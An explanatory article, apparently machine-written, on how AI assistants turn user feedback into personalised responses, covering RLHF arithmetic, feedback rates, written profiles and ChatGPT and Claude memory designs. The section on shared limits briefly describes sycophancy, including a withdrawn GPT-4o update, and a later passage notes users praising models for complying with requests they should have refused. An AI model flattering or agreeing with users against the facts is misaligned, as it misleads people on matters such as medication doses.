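# How AI assistants turn user preference signals into personalised responses

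## What the pipeline does and why one model does not suit everyone

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece according to learned probabilities. Companies shape these models using the judgements of many people, so a new user gets much the same assistant as everyone else. Personalisation means trying to make the assistant answer a particular person the way they want. This can involve small matters of style, such as length and tone, or larger considerations, such as what the person eats, already knows or believes.

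An assistant that adapts to its user runs a loop with four stages:

1. It collects preference signals, meaning anything a user says or does that is evidence of how they want the assistant to respond. A rating or a standing instruction is an explicit signal. An edit, a retry or an abandoned chat is an implicit signal.
2. It stores what it has gathered in a user profile. A written profile is text that a person can read, and a numerical profile is a set of numbers.
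3. It makes the response depend on the profile, which researchers call conditioning. The simplest way is to paste the profile into the prompt.
4. It learns from the reaction. The new evidence can correct this user's profile, retrain the model that everyone shares, or both.

Maya, an invented user, is a vegetarian nurse who wants short answers at work and long ones when she studies. One morning on the ward, she asks how to store an opened vial of insulin and gets six paragraphs. In her follow-up message (the next thing a user writes after a response), she asks for something shorter because she is on shift. The system adds "prefers short answers" to her profile. At noon she asks about a drug's side effects. The system puts that line into the prompt with her question and returns three sentences, which suits her. In the evening, while studying for an exam, she asks how the kidneys regulate potassium.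 She gets three sentences again and complains.

The response went wrong because the words "on shift" were missing from her profile. The system now has to learn from her complaint, and it should limit the preference to work rather than delete it. Her two messages together make it likely that the preference applies only at work, though she doesn't say so in either. Her profile also records that she is vegetarian, which has no bearing on insulin or potassium and should be left out of both answers.

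### Where the scheme comes from

The loop is much older than language models. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that recommended novels and had all four stages. New users described themselves in a few words. Each word could activate stereotypes, which were clusters of likely traits, each with a confidence rating. Grundy merged these into a model of the user and looked for a book to match. In Rich's sample dialogue, a user turns down a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. Grundy goes through its reasons for the suggestion one at a time until he confirms that the relationship of man to God does not interest him. Grundy had assumed it did because he described himself as Jewish, and it now replaces that assumption.

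Rich watched 23 people use the program Grundy. With the user model switched on, they called 102 suggestions good and 39 bad, a success rate of 72%. With random suggestions, the figures were 54 and 60, or 47%. The comparison slightly favours the model because in the random condition Grundy also described each book by randomly chosen features, so some of the gap may come from better descriptions rather than better choices of book. "Good" meant only that the user thought they might like the book.

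In a later article, *Users are individuals* (1983), Rich argued against designing for a "canonical", or typical, user. For text editors, a study of experts suggested that commands should take as few keystrokes as possible, while a study of beginners suggested full English-like words. An interface halfway between the two would suit neither group.

Designers of news filters faced the same choice between predicting each reader's taste and giving everyone one score. In *GroupLens*, Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) described a system for Usenet, a network of discussion boards, in which readers rated articles from 1 to 5. It predicted each reader's score for a new article from the ratings of people who had agreed with that reader before. They contrasted this with a system by Maltz that combined all ratings of an article into one score for everybody. That single score ignored differences in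 taste, but they acknowledged that Maltz's system scaled better because its servers could exchange summaries instead of individual ratings.

A recommender picks from existing items, whereas a language model writes a new response each time, so a preference can affect any sentence of it. The evidence for that preference may also be scattered across old conversations. Two surveys from 2025 adapted the older scheme to this setting. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle of preference memory, personalised generation and feedback. *Modeling and Optimizing User Preferences in AI Copilots* (Afzoon, Jahanandish and colleagues, 2025) covers assistants that work alongside people on complex tasks such as programming. It traces preferences from input channels to a stored representation, then to the response, then to optimisation from feedback. The two schemes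 match if the memory phase in the first is split into collecting and storing preferences.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the loop to agents, which plan and act with outside tools as well as write. In an agent, the profile also shapes the plan and the actions. If an agent orders Maya's lunch, a wrong entry in her profile can leave her without a meal she can eat, which is worse than a clumsy paragraph. Xu and colleagues add that most existing methods cover only some of the capabilities involved. The surveys agree on how the parts should fit together, but that doesn't show that anyone has built a complete, working system.

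### How a model learns from everyone at once

A loop is useful even though companies already train their models on what people like, because of how that training treats disagreement among people.

Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The standard way to fit a policy to people's tastes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much people will like a response. Finally, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the policy towards higher scores.

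RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training on text. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People also differ most on these matters. Two users will usually agree on whether a sum is right but may want different amounts of explanation with it.

To get from comparisons to numbers, the reward model usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

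P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two responses to the same request. The probability that a person picks a depends only on the gap r(a) − r(b). It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Training then adjusts the policy to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained on reward alone can produce text that scores well but reads badly. The penalty equals a coefficient β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024)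 gives the exact solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). When β is small, small differences in reward change these probabilities a lot.

### Sixty per cent short, forty per cent long

Suppose that 60% of users always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. Developers collect comparisons from all of them and fit one reward model. Call the reward gap between short and long d. The fitting procedure maximises

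0.6 × ln sigmoid(d) + 0.4 × ln(1 − sigmoid(d))

and this is highest when sigmoid(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The reward model now slightly favours short answers, which seems a fair summary of the data.

If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of giving a short answer are e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. It therefore gives short answers about 98% of the time and long answers only about 2% of the time, even though 40% of people always prefer long ones.

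The exact figure depends on β and the starting model. At β = 1 the policy would keep the 60/40 split, at 0.5 it would answer short 69% of the time, and at 0.2 it would do so 88% of the time. A model that began with 90% long answers would end, at β = 0.1, with about 87% short ones. Real training also involves far more than one choice between two lengths. But whenever β is below 1 and the starting model gives short and long answers equally often, the policy will give the majority's preferred length more often than the majority's share of the preferences.

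Part of the problem is that the reward model gives each response a single reward, so the Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared taste. If everyone in a different population picked the short answer at random 60% of the time, their comparisons would look the same as the divided population's once the names were removed, and the fitted gap would again be 0.405. A policy that nearly always answers short would do little harm to these people, but in the divided population it gives two users in five the wrong answer almost every time.

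A policy that matched the proportions of users' preferences would look fairer but serve people worse overall, because it would choose lengths without regard to who is asking. Guan and colleagues define the social preference as the average of individual preferences over all users, which here is 60% short and 40% long. A policy that copied this average would give a random user the preferred length only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with almost 60% for the lopsided policy. A policy that took account of who is asking could satisfy everyone in the example.

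Skipping the reward model does not help either. Direct preference optimisation, which Afzoon and colleagues present as the simpler alternative to RLHF, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its standard form is based on the same formula and penalty, and its ideal solution on these data would also be 98%.

### A policy that depends on the user

The pooled reward has no input for the individual user. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, add one. Their reward, r(x, y, u), measures how well response y to request x satisfies user u. The goal is a policy π(y | x, u), the probability of each response given the request and the user, that maximises the expected reward for each user separately. Xie and colleagues point out that the policies can share most of their parameters, or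 can all be one model with different user information in its prompt, so each user doesn't necessarily need a separate model.

The definition is hard to apply because each user provides little data. A pooled reward model can draw on comparisons from thousands of people, whereas Maya supplies a handful of signals a week, most of them about something other than style. Xie and colleagues call this the problem of sparse feedback. One remedy is to borrow evidence from similar users, as GroupLens did with its ratings. However, what holds for most of a group can be wrong for a particular member, a problem already seen in Grundy. Another remedy is to simplify the reward, for instance to a few personal weights on features such as length.

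Sorting people into types would not be enough either, because Maya belongs to the 60% in the morning and to the 40% in the evening. Xie and colleagues point out that the same person can want different styles in different contexts, so the policy has to use both the profile and the circumstances of the request. People also change over time. When Maya later starts to eat fish, a profile that was accurate for years will lead to the wrong recipes until something in the loop corrects it.

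### Shared limits and personal preferences

An assistant should not serve every preference fully, and some it should not serve at all. Guan and colleagues describe the usual ordering, in which helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness come first and the system satisfies personal preferences within the limits they set. Because Maya likes short answers, the assistant may leave the background out of a reply about dosage, but it may not leave out a warning that would change what she does next. If she has the dose wrong, the assistant should tell her so, even if she has rewarded agreement in the past. Agreeing with her would be sycophancy, which means offering agreement or praise when the user needs correcting. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of this fault.

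If shared values are only heavily weighted, a strong enough personal preference can still override them. Guan and colleagues say both that universal values take precedence and that they carry weights determined by ethical principles, but precedence is guaranteed only if the values act as limits that no preference can override.

Guan and colleagues themselves report a serious objection, which is that letting one central body set the objectives risks imposing the values of the model's creators on every user. In practice, the limits on personalisation are mostly written by the company that sells the assistant. The survey's examples show how hard it is to keep those limits neutral. Asked what happens after death, the system describes brain activity and organ function to one user and assures another of eternal life through faith in Christ. The survey lists the second user's wish for more biblical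 teaching under honesty, so honesty changes with the user here, although it was supposed to stay fixed while style varied. An atheist could call the second answer dishonest, and a believer could say much the same of a rule that forbade it.

The objection is strongest on questions like that one, where people disagree about the limit itself. It is much weaker on Maya's ward, where the wrong dose of insulin does the same harm whatever the patient or nurse believes.

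## The signals users give and what each one shows

Maya's evening complaint gave the system evidence about her preferences. Users usually give it much less, because they read the answer and leave. How much an assistant can learn about a person depends on how often that person leaves evidence and how many explanations fit it.

### Standing instructions

The most direct evidence of a user's preferences is a standing instruction, such as a line on a settings page asking for short answers. It takes a minute to write and applies from then on. But the user may write it too broadly, asking for short answers everywhere when they want them only at work, or forget about it after their tastes change. The instruction also may not include the reason for the preference. The studies below count ratings and messages, not standing instructions, so they don't show how many people write one.

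### Ratings and reactions

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) tested alternatives, but participants mostly preferred the thumbs. One complained that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Some saw the thumbs as a vote and looked for another way to report anything serious.

Few users rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total. The rated turns came from 2% of conversations. Users of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientists, rated under 2% of reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026).

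If one response in 1,000 gets a reaction and Maya receives 20 responses a day, she reacts once every 50 days, or about seven times a year. Each reaction records only "good" or "bad", and she may have been reacting to the length, the tone or a mistake. Seven reactions are too few to distinguish her tastes at work from her tastes when studying. At Cider Chat's rate she would react about once every eight days, which is still slow for someone whose diet is about to change.

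A rating also doesn't compare one response with another. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude, warns that each rating covers a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the user would have rated a different response. A thumbs-up from Maya doesn't show that she preferred six paragraphs to three sentences, since she never saw the three sentences. Buttons also differ in meaning. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found that at Meta, Love reactions were more closely linked to users staying than thumbs-up reactions were.

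### Who reacts, and what silence means

The users who react are not a random sample. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe ratings as "missing not at random", meaning that a response's quality affects whether it gets rated. They cite a deployed system, documented in an earlier filing of their method, where estimated quality was 34% based on ratings and 83% after correction.

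A gap like that doesn't require an extreme difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users react. Suppose 830 of 1,000 responses are good and 170 are bad. If 1% of satisfied users and 9.5% of dissatisfied users react, the company sees about 8 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, and concludes that a third of its answers are good.

Ratings alone aren't enough to correct for rater bias, because a good system with raters who lean negative can get the same counts as a bad system with even-handed raters. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased ratings on a public dataset with a stand-in for true quality. The raw average differed from that stand-in by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best model was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed a rough estimate of how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up. Models without that information were off by 22 to 33 points.

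One person's ratings can have the same bias. If Maya rates answers only when they annoy her, the system learns little about the answers she was happy with.

A user's silence after an answer shouldn't be counted as either approval or disapproval. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had trained judges review search sessions, including video recordings, on a search engine that can answer questions directly on the results page. The judges considered 53.2% of the 1,895 searches that ended without a click successful, and 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample deliberately over-represented difficult sessions, so these are not the rates in ordinary traffic, and the judges inferred success without asking the searchers. The study also covered search rather than chat, but a chat user who reads an answer about insulin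 and puts the phone away behaves the same way as one who gives up.

When someone abandons a search, time spent on the page, limited scrolling and no reworded search together suggest that they found the answer. A model using such clues reached 68% balanced accuracy on abandoned searches, where guessing would give 50%. Link clicks are easier to interpret. In one of Asta's tools, users clicked links on at least 15% of reports, and those who did were more likely to return than those who gave a thumbs-up.

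A system can also avoid guessing what an unclear reaction means. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instructs a language model to judge whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Silence, moving on, sarcasm and thanks for the effort all count as unclear. This rule discards a lot of data, but it seems sensible for a profile, where one wrong inference can affect hundreds of later answers.

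### Follow-up messages and retries

Users complain in words far more often than they press feedback buttons. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports an early count based on 300 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. Of the 223 conversations left after filtering, 77, or about a third, contained feedback. Of the 101 cases of feedback in them, 37 repeated or rephrased the request, 24 asked for clarification, 18 pointed out a fault and how to fix it, 13 pointed out a fault without saying how to fix it, and only 9 were positive. The imbalance makes sense because a correction, unlike thanks, may get the user a better answer.

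Later counts vary a great deal:

- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, another public collection. Dissatisfied conversations outnumbered satisfied ones by 13,582 to 5,447.
- Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback made up more than half of the messages at later turns.
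- Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, studied almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, in data running to September 2026. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%.

Much of the difference between these rates comes from what each team counted. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 check each message against a fixed list of criteria, then counted the conversations with at least one match. Liu, Zhang and Choi counted single messages and included requests for missing detail. Long conversations may be long because something went wrong. The coding sessions come from early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, and many of them correct their agents meticulously. These rates can't be assumed to hold for other users, such as a nurse on a ward, but they are all well above the rates for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

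Users also tend to give a reason in their follow-up messages. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a small model repaired 78% of planted errors when given feedback on them written by a language model, and 43% without it. In cases with real users' comments, the rates were 53% with the comments and 26% without, but human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic judge on those cases.

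The same paper gives a rough idea of how much feedback is personal. A model classified 47.9% of negative comments as holding a lesson for everyone who might ask the same question. One of the rejected comments came from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. That comment is useful in a personal profile, but anyone training a shared model would want to drop it. The rejected comments probably also include some that are too vague to help anyone, so they shouldn't all be counted as personal.

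Even a clear message can mislead an assistant about what a user prefers. If Maya asks for a shorter answer, she may only want short answers during her shift. If she rewords a question, she may have asked the wrong thing the first time. Praise can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi found users praising models for going along with requests that the models should have refused.

Retries carry less information than complaints. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) reports a survey in which 94.1% of participants said they correct a chatbot with a follow-up message, 70.6% said they edit an earlier prompt and resend it, and 23.5% said they restart the conversation. These percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so the sample was probably very small. When someone restarts, the system never receives the complaint, and the log shows an abandoned chat followed by a new one.

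Feedback is scarce partly because of how the products are designed. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface with aids to address each barrier. In a test with 20 people, it drew more and better feedback than ChatGPT's interface.

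### Choices, edits and connected accounts

An assistant can show two responses and ask which is better. Unlike a thumbs-up, this gives a comparison, and the company decides how often to ask for one. The user has to read both responses, which Maya won't do on the ward. The responses usually differ in several ways at once, so the user's choice doesn't show which difference mattered.

Edits require no extra work from users, who make them for their own purposes. Afzoon and colleagues describe a method that treats small edits to a draft as weak preference signals, and later methods infer whole written profiles from edits. An edit shows exactly what the user changed but seldom why. If Maya deletes a sentence from a handover note, it may have been too long, wrong, or about a patient who has since gone home.

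Text that a user leaves unchanged is even harder to interpret. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in the users' saved work. The figure was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. The researchers point out that the higher figure could mean that the code was better or that users checked it less.

Connected accounts, such as a calendar or a shopping history, supply data continuously once the user has given permission. Maya's calendar could show that she is on shift, which her profile did not. But people don't create this data to guide an assistant, and some of it reflects other people's needs. A chicken in Maya's grocery order may be for her family. Connecting accounts also reduces the user's privacy. Afzoon and colleagues list privacy as a limitation of passive signals in general, along with how little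 direct guidance they give.

### Asking the user

Rather than wait for evidence, the assistant can ask. The difficulty is choosing a question worth the interruption. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, choose the one with the highest information gain:

gain = H(z) − expected H(z) after the answer

Here z is what the system doesn't know about the user, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely.

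Suppose that half of new users are "brief" types and half are "thorough" types. The assistant could ask whether the user wants to see the reasoning, and 90% of thorough types and 10% of brief types would say yes. Or it could ask whether the user likes tables, and 60% of thorough types and 40% of brief types would say yes. Both questions are equally likely to get a yes or a no, so a rule that picks the question with the most uncertain answer can't choose between them. But the answer about reasoning provides 0.53 bits of information about the user's type, while the answer about tables provides only 0.03. The answer about reasoning also helps the assistant predict preferences it never asked about, such as whether the user wants worked examples.

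Bose and colleagues trained a system on complete preference profiles to learn which preferences go together, then let it ask each new user five questions. Its responses matched users' preferences at a rate of 80.8%, against 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the improvement came from knowing which preferences go together. Adapting the questions to earlier answers reduced the number of questions by about one per conversation.

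All the users in that test were simulated by language models instructed to play people with given preferences. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones from about 1,000 conversations and found that the simulated ones tended to disclose more about themselves and give much more positive feedback. Bose and colleagues told their simulated users to answer minimally, which reduces the excess disclosure, but the test still doesn't show how a busy person would react to five questions.

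*When to Ask a Question* (2026) models the burden of answering questions. The assistant asks about k of a user's n preferences and guesses the rest. The user's benefit depends on how closely the result matches their preferences and how many questions they had to answer, so another question is worthwhile only if the expected improvement outweighs the nuisance. For Maya, the limit might be zero questions on shift and three at her desk.

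*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious drawback of asking questions, found in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant made three everyday decisions with an assistant, and half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three responses broke a requirement stated in the brief. In one case, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The response respected the user's wish to install it themselves, but delivery took two weeks.

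People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied than those who had not. They spent less time reviewing the response, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, and accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39%. Some extra acceptance was reasonable, since their responses fitted their preferences better. But they accepted 60% of responses when the fault was in a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Being asked about a topic seems to have reassured them that the response handled it correctly. For a system that learns from acceptance, an accepted response is therefore weaker evidence of quality when it follows a question.

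### What people say and what they reward

What users say they want can also differ from what their behaviour suggests. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of a response, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, though the survey had never mentioned it. Among responses to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

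The priorities people stated in a study by Chen and colleagues were meaningful, but they didn't translate into features that a program can easily measure. When Chen and colleagues measured the seven qualities from the text, for example by counting numbers and names as a sign of factual content, stated priorities hardly predicted ratings. The priorities did predict ratings when they used other participants' impressions of each model instead. People who cared about factuality favoured models that others found factual.

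Concrete requests were more useful than general statements of preference. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. This suggests that a request like "three sentences when I'm on shift" will help an assistant more than a statement like "I value concision".

Choices can reveal preferences that people struggle to write down. In an economics experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that as few as two choices predicted people's preferences as well as the prompts they had written. Participants often misjudged which method worked better. Learning from choices is harder in ordinary chat. The PRISM data contain a median of six conversations per person, from which Chen and colleagues could estimate personal tastes only poorly. Personal information improved their predictions of held-out choices by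 at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's shared tastes added 1.11 points.

A high rating doesn't show that a response is good for the user either. Participants also tended to perceive longer responses as more factual. If the assistant trusted Maya's ratings over what she said, it might go back to writing six paragraphs because they look well informed.

### What to record with each signal

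| Channel | How often | Cost to the user | What else could explain it | Does it give a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Unknown; applies until changed | A little writing | Too broad or out of date | Sometimes |
| Rating or reaction | 0.6% of turns in Cider Chat; under 2% of Asta reports | One click | Mood, an error, any feature of the answer | No |
| Choice between two responses | When the system offers one | Reading both | Any difference between them | No |
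| Edit to a draft | Whenever the user reworks one | None extra | Changed facts; untouched text may be unread | Shows what, seldom why |
| Follow-up message | From 12.8% of multi-turn chats to over half of later messages | Writing a message | A passing situation or a change of mind | Often |
| Retry or abandonment | Varies by product; no general rate | Little | Success, distraction, a badly worded request | Rarely |
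| Connected account | Continuous after permission | Privacy | Data about other people or purposes | No |
| Question from the assistant | When the system asks | Interruption, and less checking afterwards | The wording or the options offered | If the question asks for one |

Because each signal has so many possible explanations, the system should store its circumstances along with the preference. It should record who gave the signal, since Maya's sister may borrow her tablet and ask for a steak recipe. It should also record the date, so that a later request for salmon can override an old "vegetarian" entry, and the context, because "shorter" meant something different on the ward than it would have at her desk.

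An assistant needs a record of what each user has agreed to. A user who connects their calendar so that the assistant can book appointments hasn't agreed to let it work out their shifts and adjust its answers to them. The assistant can ask once for permission to do this and keep the user's reply with the data.

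## Written profiles: inferring preferences and keeping them current

A written profile condenses a user's messages, such as Maya's request for a shorter answer and her later complaint about a short one, into a few sentences that fit in a prompt. The language model that writes these sentences can infer too much from a message or leave a sentence in the profile long after it has stopped being true.

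### From messages to sentences

The work has five steps, though a system may run several of them in a single call to a model.

1. **Extract.** The model picks out what bears on preferences. It keeps Maya's request and her complaint, and skips her questions about insulin and potassium.
2. **Generalise.** It turns each message into a statement about future cases. "Wants short answers" covers too much, and "wanted a short answer about insulin" covers almost nothing. "Wants short answers at work" is about right.
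3. **Merge.** It combines statements that mean the same thing, so that ten requests for brevity leave one line in the profile.
4. **Resolve conflicts.** Short answers at work and long ones at her desk can both stand, because they apply in different places. "Vegetarian" and "eats salmon" can't, so the model has to work out which is true now.
5. **Store.** It saves the result, ideally with a link to the messages behind it.

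Generalising is the hardest step, because a message rarely shows how far the preference behind it extends.

### Explaining a user's edits

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, an early system of this kind for a writing assistant whose user corrects its drafts. If the user changes a draft by more than a set amount, a language model compares the two versions and writes a short phrase to explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores the phrase with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar past ones (one or five), merges their phrases and adds the result to the prompt. If the user hardly changes a draft, CIPHER stores the phrase it had just used, because a model asked to explain nonexistent edits would only answer that the user has no preferences.

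Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 documents, with GPT-4 simulating a user who wanted a different style for each kind of document. For example, the user wanted Wikipedia pages turned into bullet points and news articles into stories for young children. CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

The same experiment included two methods that inferred one preference and applied it to every document, regardless of context. They helped a little with emails. With summaries, they led to 20% and 35% more editing than learning no preferences, although the second figure varied a lot between runs.

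CIPHER's summaries needed five times as much editing as those from an assistant that knew the user's true preferences. Gao and colleagues found that most failures came from the step where the model explains an edit. It often missed that the user wanted something brief.

### Training the summariser by its results

Nothing in CIPHER teaches the model to write better explanations. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train a summariser to do this. It reads a user's signals and writes a summary, which earns a reward if it helps a second model favour the responses that the user preferred. For a request x, a summary z, and a pair of responses of which the user preferred one, the loss is

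loss = −ln sigmoid(β × [g(preferred) − g(rejected)])

g(y) = ln(π(y | x, z) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model that writes responses with the summary in its prompt, and π_ref is a fixed reference model that doesn't see the summary. The quantity g(y) measures how much more likely response y is under π than under π_ref. The loss is the one used in direct preference optimisation, with a summary added.

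If the summary changes nothing, both values of g are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If it favours the preferred response enough that the expression inside the sigmoid equals 2, the loss falls to 0.13. A generic summary such as "likes clear and helpful answers" tends to raise both values of g equally, so the loss stays close to 0.69.

Ordinary backpropagation can't pass through sampled text, so POPI trains its summariser with reinforcement learning. The summariser writes eight summaries for each user, and training makes those with lower losses more likely. A Kullback-Leibler penalty, like the one in RLHF, keeps the summariser close to its starting point so that its summaries stay readable. Developers can then also use the same loss to train the model that writes the responses.

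One test, ELIX, uses scientific explanations for five levels of education. The summariser saw four of each user's choices. An LLM judge (a language model that compares responses) preferred responses written with POPI's summaries to unpersonalised ones 63.8% of the time. The figure was 47.4% with summaries from an untrained summariser and 49.3% with the raw choices pasted into the prompt, so neither beat unpersonalised responses. POPI's summaries averaged 53 tokens, the word pieces that models read, while the raw choices took up 3,175. Shortening the untrained summaries to a similar length made no difference, so the improvement came from the content of POPI's summaries.

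The summaries also worked with eight other models not used in training, with an average win rate of 70.8% on ELIX. The average was lower, at 52.6%, on a role-playing test. Each user in that test had supplied eight choices on scattered topics, which revealed little about the person.

POPI assumes that preferences are stable, so it can write one summary per user and keep reusing it. That would work for Maya until she changed her diet, which would make her summary outdated.

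### What summarisers get wrong

The simplest mistake is to treat a single request as a lasting preference. If Maya asks for a table of drug interactions, a summariser that extracts preferences may record "prefers tables", and she will then get tables whatever she asks about. A system can guard against this by waiting until a request recurs before recording a preference, unless the user says something like "from now on".

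Summarisers also fill gaps with generic preferences. In one of POPI's tests, the user preferred positive reviews, but the untrained summariser described the qualities of any well-written review. CIPHER's instructions may encourage this, since the summariser must give the user's "generic preference" and include only preferences that are "widely used".

A model can also fill a gap in a profile with a stereotype. If it knows that Maya is a nurse, it might write that she likes clinical vocabulary, even though she has never said so. Grundy, a system that recommended novels, rated its confidence in such guesses, but a sentence in a written profile looks the same whether it came from ten messages or from a guess.

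Training a summariser on its results can still encourage stereotyping, because it rewards anything that predicts choices on average. On AlignX, a benchmark built from forum discussions, an unpersonalised model scores 50% by definition. POPI's summaries of users' demographic details raised the score to 60%, while its summaries of their past choices left it at 50%.

Other mistakes come from dropping the circumstances, as when the words "on shift" never reached Maya's profile. These mistakes are hard to repair later if the system keeps only the finished sentence. ChatGPT's first memory feature had this weakness. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, its entries weren't linked to specific conversations.

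### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the three designs OpenAI has used for ChatGPT's memory. The first, from April 2024, was a list of "saved memories". The model added entries during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The list missed much of what people mentioned in passing, and its entries went out of date and could contradict each other. An OpenAI FAQ, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, gives the example of a user whose entries included both training for a marathon and a sprained ankle.

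In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT that it calls dreaming. It reads many past chats and writes memories from them, so users no longer have to ask ChatGPT to remember things. At first it only supplemented the list of saved memories, because it wasn't good enough to work alone.

The redesign of June 2026 made dreaming the basis of the whole system. Users see a summary of what it has gathered, which they can correct. OpenAI judges the result by three tests:

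- Does ChatGPT carry useful context into later chats?
- Does it follow preferences and constraints, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian?
- Does it stay current as time passes?

OpenAI reports improvements on all three tests in its own evaluations. Its examples for the third test mostly involve the calendar. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" should become "You went to Singapore in July 2026". A system can make that correction from the date alone, but it can't infer from the date that Maya has stopped being vegetarian. If it keeps offering her lentils, it will seem to pass the second test while failing the third.

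Cost had limited who could use dreaming, because a model has to process many old conversations in the background for each user. OpenAI says it has cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it was, which allowed it to start offering them the feature.

Some people preferred the list. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user describes having relied on saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer". That use depends on exact wording, which a process that keeps rewriting the text can't guarantee. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how users can switch back to the list where the option is available, and warns that the new summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers.

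Anthropic moved in the opposite direction with its assistant Claude. Claude's older memory was a summary of the user's conversations, updated every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude now saves separate topics during a chat, so a change the user mentions in one conversation is available in the next. On paid plans, it can also search the text of old chats.

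Each Claude project has its own memory, which preserves some context. If Maya keeps her exam revision in a project, Claude stores her preference for long answers there, but may also refer to it in chats outside the project.

An assistant that saves entries during a chat records a change as soon as the user states it. Background synthesis is slower but can detect a pattern that no single chat reveals. Neither company compares its design with the other's, so it's unclear which keeps a profile more accurate.

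### How quickly to change a stored preference

Preference drift is change over time in what a user wants. One simple way to follow it is an exponential moving average, which gives recent signals more weight than old ones:

m(t) = a × s(t) + (1 − a) × m(t − 1)

The latest signal, s(t), is 1 if it fits the stored preference and 0 if it contradicts it. The running estimate is m, and a sets how much each new signal counts.

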